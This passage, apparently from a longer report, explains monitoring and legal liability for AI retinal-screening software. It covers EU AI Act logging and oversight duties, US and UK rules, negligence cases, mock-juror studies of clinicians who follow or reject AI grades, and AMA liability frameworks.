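Some organisations have begun to build monitoring into routine work. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and its fracture-detection software, then used the lessons in a checklist for later AI projects. The trust has used the checklist in other projects but doesn't treat this as independent validation. The American Medical Association advises organisations to name a team to monitor each tool, including at least a clinician, a data scientist or statistician, and an administrative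 leader.

A clinic can also use its existing system for reporting safety incidents. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, cites guidance that counts near misses and declining AI performance as patient safety events. If a clinician catches proliferative retinopathy in an eye that the AI graded as healthy, the case is a near miss, and the clinic should investigate it even though the patient was not harmed.

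No particular monitoring method has strong evidence behind it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. The case for auditing a random sample of results where clinicians agreed with the AI rests on statistical reasoning rather than on trials showing that fewer patients lose their sight.

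## Legal duties and liability

Most of the checks described so far are good practice rather than legal requirements. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require many medical AI systems to keep logs and allow people to override them. US and UK law mostly relies on older rules about medical devices, health records and negligence. None of the main rules explicitly requires a clinician to give a reason for rejecting an AI grade.

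### The EU AI Act

The Act's most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for almost all software that supplies information for diagnosis, so a company that sold MultiRetNet to European clinics for screening would have to meet the high-risk duties.

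The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, moved the start date for medical devices to 2 August 2028. It set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as software for sorting job applicants. Software already on sale by the deadline generally stays outside the rules until its developer changes the design significantly. The rules for medical devices could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to the devices directly.

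Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. That person must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, and the system must help them remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy the duty on automation bias, even if it didn't change how graders behaved.

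Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every result. A programme could probably let software send most patients who screen negative straight to recall, as in the English studies, as long as staff could monitor the system and reverse its decisions.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that developers and clinics can trace risks and monitor performance. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention probabilities, saliency maps or reason codes. If a clinician enters her override in the clinic's own record system, the AI product's log might not include it.

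Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises the clinic's duties under Article 26. The clinic must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A grader who needs a supervisor's permission for every override arguably lacks that authority.

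### How long to keep the log

| Rule | What an organisation must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs under the developer's control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Automatic logs under the clinic's control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | The developer's technical documentation | Ten years after the product goes on sale |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Security policies and other required security documents | Six years |
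| NHS records code | Most adult hospital records | Eight years after the last contact |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for eye screening. Eye B's patient returned after a year, and by then a clinic that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the record of the override.

Legal claims can arrive years after screening. In England, a patient usually has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives three years from that point, with an outer limit of ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The safest rule is to keep the audit record for at least as long as the patient's medical record.

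### Rules in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't "acquire, process, or analyze" a medical image or certain other signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
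- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Retinal grading software fails the first condition. Adding a heatmap and an override button might help it meet the fourth, but the product would still be a device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. The agency couldn't relax the rule on images, because that rule is in the statute.

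Permission to bill for an AI analysis is separate from legal permission to use the software. According to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, hospitals could bill for some AI analyses under a proposed scheme, even though the software might still need FDA clearance before anyone could lawfully use it.

Clearance also comes with an intended use, which can matter in a lawsuit. McNamara and colleagues cite a letter in which the FDA reminded clinicians that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain isn't diagnostic and can't rule out a blockage. A radiologist who treated an unflagged scan as showing no blockage would be using the software for a use the FDA had not cleared.

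HIPAA's security rule requires healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and to give each user a unique identifier. These measures help show who opened Eye B's images, but the rule doesn't require the clinic to store the AI grade or the clinician's reason for rejecting it.

Even basic access records may be hard to assemble. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) describes AI tools that read patient records through shared accounts, so nobody can trace the access to a person. In a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals by Balonis's company, Kiteworks, half said they couldn't produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The answers are self-reported, and Kiteworks sells software for controlling access to data.

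The federal certification rule for health-record software comes closer to requiring an override log. Certified products must let users give feedback on certain decision-support messages and must be able to export that feedback with the message, action taken, user, date, location and any comment. This requirement covers rules based on published evidence, such as guideline reminders, but not predictive models, so it wouldn't cover MultiRetNet's grades. A December 2025 proposal, HTI-5, would cut back the separate requirements for information about how predictive models are designed and tested.

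Few of the new state laws apply to image screening. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026. The health laws it describes mostly limit insurers' use of AI to deny coverage or restrict AI in mental health care. A more relevant California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI. Whether it covers a separate eye clinic depends on how it defines a facility. Texas Senate Bill 1188, a 2025 law, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they tell patients about it and review the records it creates, which is not the same as rereading the image.

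### UK screening programmes

A UK screening programme can't adopt grading software simply because a company has permission to sell it. The UK National Screening Committee advises governments on changes to programmes and assesses them against 20 criteria. Macdonald and colleagues explain that the committee received a proposal in 2019 to use machine-learning software in England. A 2021 review found enough evidence to consider some products safe and better value than human grading, but recommended more work on social and ethical questions. Scotland has used an older, rules-based grading program since 2011.

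The committee judges the whole screening pathway rather than the software alone. Macdonald and colleagues want studies to report which diseased eyes the software misses, because classifying an eye with sight-threatening disease as healthy does far more harm than classifying a healthy eye as mildly diseased.

Software in Great Britain also has to meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. NHS organisations that introduce it must follow the clinical safety standard DCB0160, which requires them to keep a hazard log and explain how they control each hazard. One obvious hazard to log is that a grader accepts a wrong AI grade, but the standard doesn't prescribe an override form.

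UK data protection law restricts significant decisions that use health data and involve no meaningful human input. It is unclear whether returning a patient to routine recall is significant enough for the restriction to apply. A programme that clears patients by software alone should resolve this question before it begins doing so and give patients a way to request a human reading.

### Followed or rejected, right or wrong

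Few countries have special liability rules for AI errors. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organization's European region reported having such rules. Most claims against clinicians therefore depend on ordinary negligence law. Even if a grade was wrong, the patient generally has to prove that the clinician didn't take reasonable care and that this caused an injury.

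| | AI grade right | AI grade wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Little exposure, since the patient got the right grade | Exposed if a reasonable reader would have noticed the error |
| Clinician rejected it | Exposed if the rejection was unreasonable; the AI grade is evidence that the disease was detectable | Little exposure, if her replacement grade was right |

A clinician who accepts an AI grade of "no retinopathy" for an eye with obvious new vessels can't expect the grade to excuse her, because reading the photograph was her job. If the only sign was a microaneurysm that most graders would have missed, the patient has a much weaker case and may also struggle to show that the delay in diagnosis caused any loss of sight.

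Rejecting a correct AI grade is harder to defend. The patient's lawyer can argue that the clinician dismissed a warning. The clinician can answer that the software often gives false alarms or that the image supported the decision, but will need evidence for either claim.

*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), an English case about cervical screening, suggests how a court might treat a doubtful image. Screeners had classed smears as negative although they contained abnormal cells, and the women later developed cancer. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because a reasonably competent screener should have had absolute confidence before passing those slides as clear. By the same reasoning, a grader who isn't sure that an eye is healthy would be safer sending it to a senior reader than changing "non-proliferative" to "no retinopathy".

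Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that US law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who follows the usual standard of care is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI recommended something better. This could change if the standard comes to include using AI and following its recommendations.

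### Experiments with mock jurors

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI result affects blame. They recruited 1,334 US adults online. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The versions differed only in their information about AI. The table shows the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

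| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive results are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also learned how rarely the AI was wrong about scans it cleared. Contradicting a correct AI result made things worse for the radiologist, by 17 points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed all of that penalty for the brain bleed but only part of it for the cancer.

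*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an older experiment on treatment decisions rather than image reading. The researchers gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection.

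Both experiments suggest that jurors consider whether a clinician agreed with the AI, and that a clinician who contradicts it may have more to explain. But the participants read short written cases and gave individual answers, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another. Neither experiment involved retinal images or a clinician who had recorded her reason for an override. The results also have little bearing on England, where judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury.

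### Does a logged override protect the clinician?

Becker's Hospital Review recommends logging each override with a brief rationale because the resulting trail "protects patients and clinicians". This is only partly true, as Eye B's log shows.

The log would help the clinician by showing that she had the photograph open for more than a minute, recorded "no retinopathy" before seeing the AI grade, and then gave a reason for keeping that finding. If independent readers also found no lesion in the original photograph, she would have a strong defence.

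The same log would show that the software gave non-proliferative disease a probability of 0.95, and that she dismissed this result 87 seconds later. She commented that the OCT scan was badly registered. Without that comment, it would have been harder to prove that she had noticed the problem. A lawyer would still ask why she didn't repeat the scan before cancelling the referral, and the log doesn't record her reason.

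Evidence of an override can survive even if the log omits it. The AI grade may remain in the image archive or on the developer's servers, and the final grade is in the patient's record. Courts can also order a hospital to produce its access logs, as a New York appeals court did in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). Without a recorded reason, the clinician would have to reconstruct one from memory, perhaps years later, when she has an obvious interest in the answer.

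On balance, a record made at the time of the override protects a clinician who looked carefully and acted on what she found, and rightly harms one who didn't. "Photograph sharp, no lesion" is a better defence than "clinician disagreement" because another reader can check it. A reason added after a complaint is very weak evidence, and changing the original entry could do more damage than the override.

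The mock-juror results suggest that the clinic should also keep a dated record of the model's local error rates. If half of the model's positive grades at that clinic were false alarms, the clinician's doubts would look more reasonable. The figures would need to predate the dispute and come from an audit that sampled acceptances as well as overrides.

Staff may be less willing to take part in such audits if they fear that every finding will be used in court. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep safety reviews confidential when a hospital prepares them for a registered patient safety organisation. This protection doesn't extend to the original medical record. Labelling a document "safety" doesn't make it confidential either, so a US clinic should get legal advice on how to separate its quality reviews from Eye B's grades and log.

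### Doctors, hospitals and developers

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. According to Balonis, it makes physicians answerable for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise, and healthcare organisations for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI. The framework also states that a physician's oversight can't substitute for adequate evidence and system design. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that developers also have responsibilities.

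The AMA divides responsibility among three parties, and its framework is a policy position that cannot change who is liable in court. As an association of physicians, the AMA also has an interest in the outcome. The claim in the headline of Balonis's article that the policy "shifts risk" to health systems' access logs goes too far. But Balonis has a point about evidence, because the hospital usually holds the records that would show who could have prevented an error.

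On 9 November the AMA's delegates committed the association to seeking laws that protect physicians who don't use an AI tool or don't follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

According to Medical Economics, an AMA representative said in 2025 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, while the prevailing view was that a physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for the outcome. Doctors can reasonably object to that view, because a grader can't inspect the training data or test the model on thousands of eyes. Cognizant adds that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for hidden defects unless they can see how confident the system is. Even a confidence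 score may not be enough, since the model can assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong grade.

Protecting clinicians from liability every time they reject an AI result would go too far. The ophthalmologist who reviewed borderline overrides in Navarre disagreed with nearly all of them. If a clinician cancels a referral without looking properly, her patient should still have a claim, whether or not software was involved. A law that protected clinicians only when their rejections were reasonable and documented would be easier to justify. Protecting them whenever they follow the AI would be just as risky, since it would reward them for accepting grades they hadn't checked.

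Hospitals can reply that they don't design the model and may have little power to negotiate with its developer. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses, under which a hospital may have to pay the developer's losses from a lawsuit even if the model caused the error. Still, the hospital chooses the product, the routing threshold and how long graders have for each patient. It can't fairly blame a grader for missing errors if it gives her more cases than she can review in the time allowed.

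Developers don't control the camera, the patient population or whether users read the instructions. A single missed case doesn't prove that a product is defective, because even a system that works as its developer described will miss some disease. A developer has a weaker defence if it knew that the model failed on certain images and didn't warn clinics.

The Product Liability Directive will make it easier to test such claims in the EU. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In the US, 510(k) clearance, the usual FDA route for imaging software, generally doesn't prevent patients from suing a developer under state law.

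A separate AMA framework, published on 13 October for AI agents that perform clinical functions, offers a useful test. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. It isn't binding either, but it can be applied to failures in eye screening:

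| Failure | Who had the best chance to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the model missed disease in blurred photographs and didn't say so | Developer |
| The clinic used a camera that the instructions excluded | Clinic |
| The clinic's viewer hid a low probability that the model had supplied | Clinic, or the company that configured the viewer |
| The grader rejected a grade without opening the photograph | Grader, although her employer may have to pay |
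| A routed case waited three months because nobody had time to read it | Clinic |

A clinic can settle some of these duties and liabilities in its contract with the developer. The contract should require the developer to report known weaknesses and hand over its logs after an incident. It should also specify who pays for a model error, and the clinic should refuse to cover losses that the developer caused.
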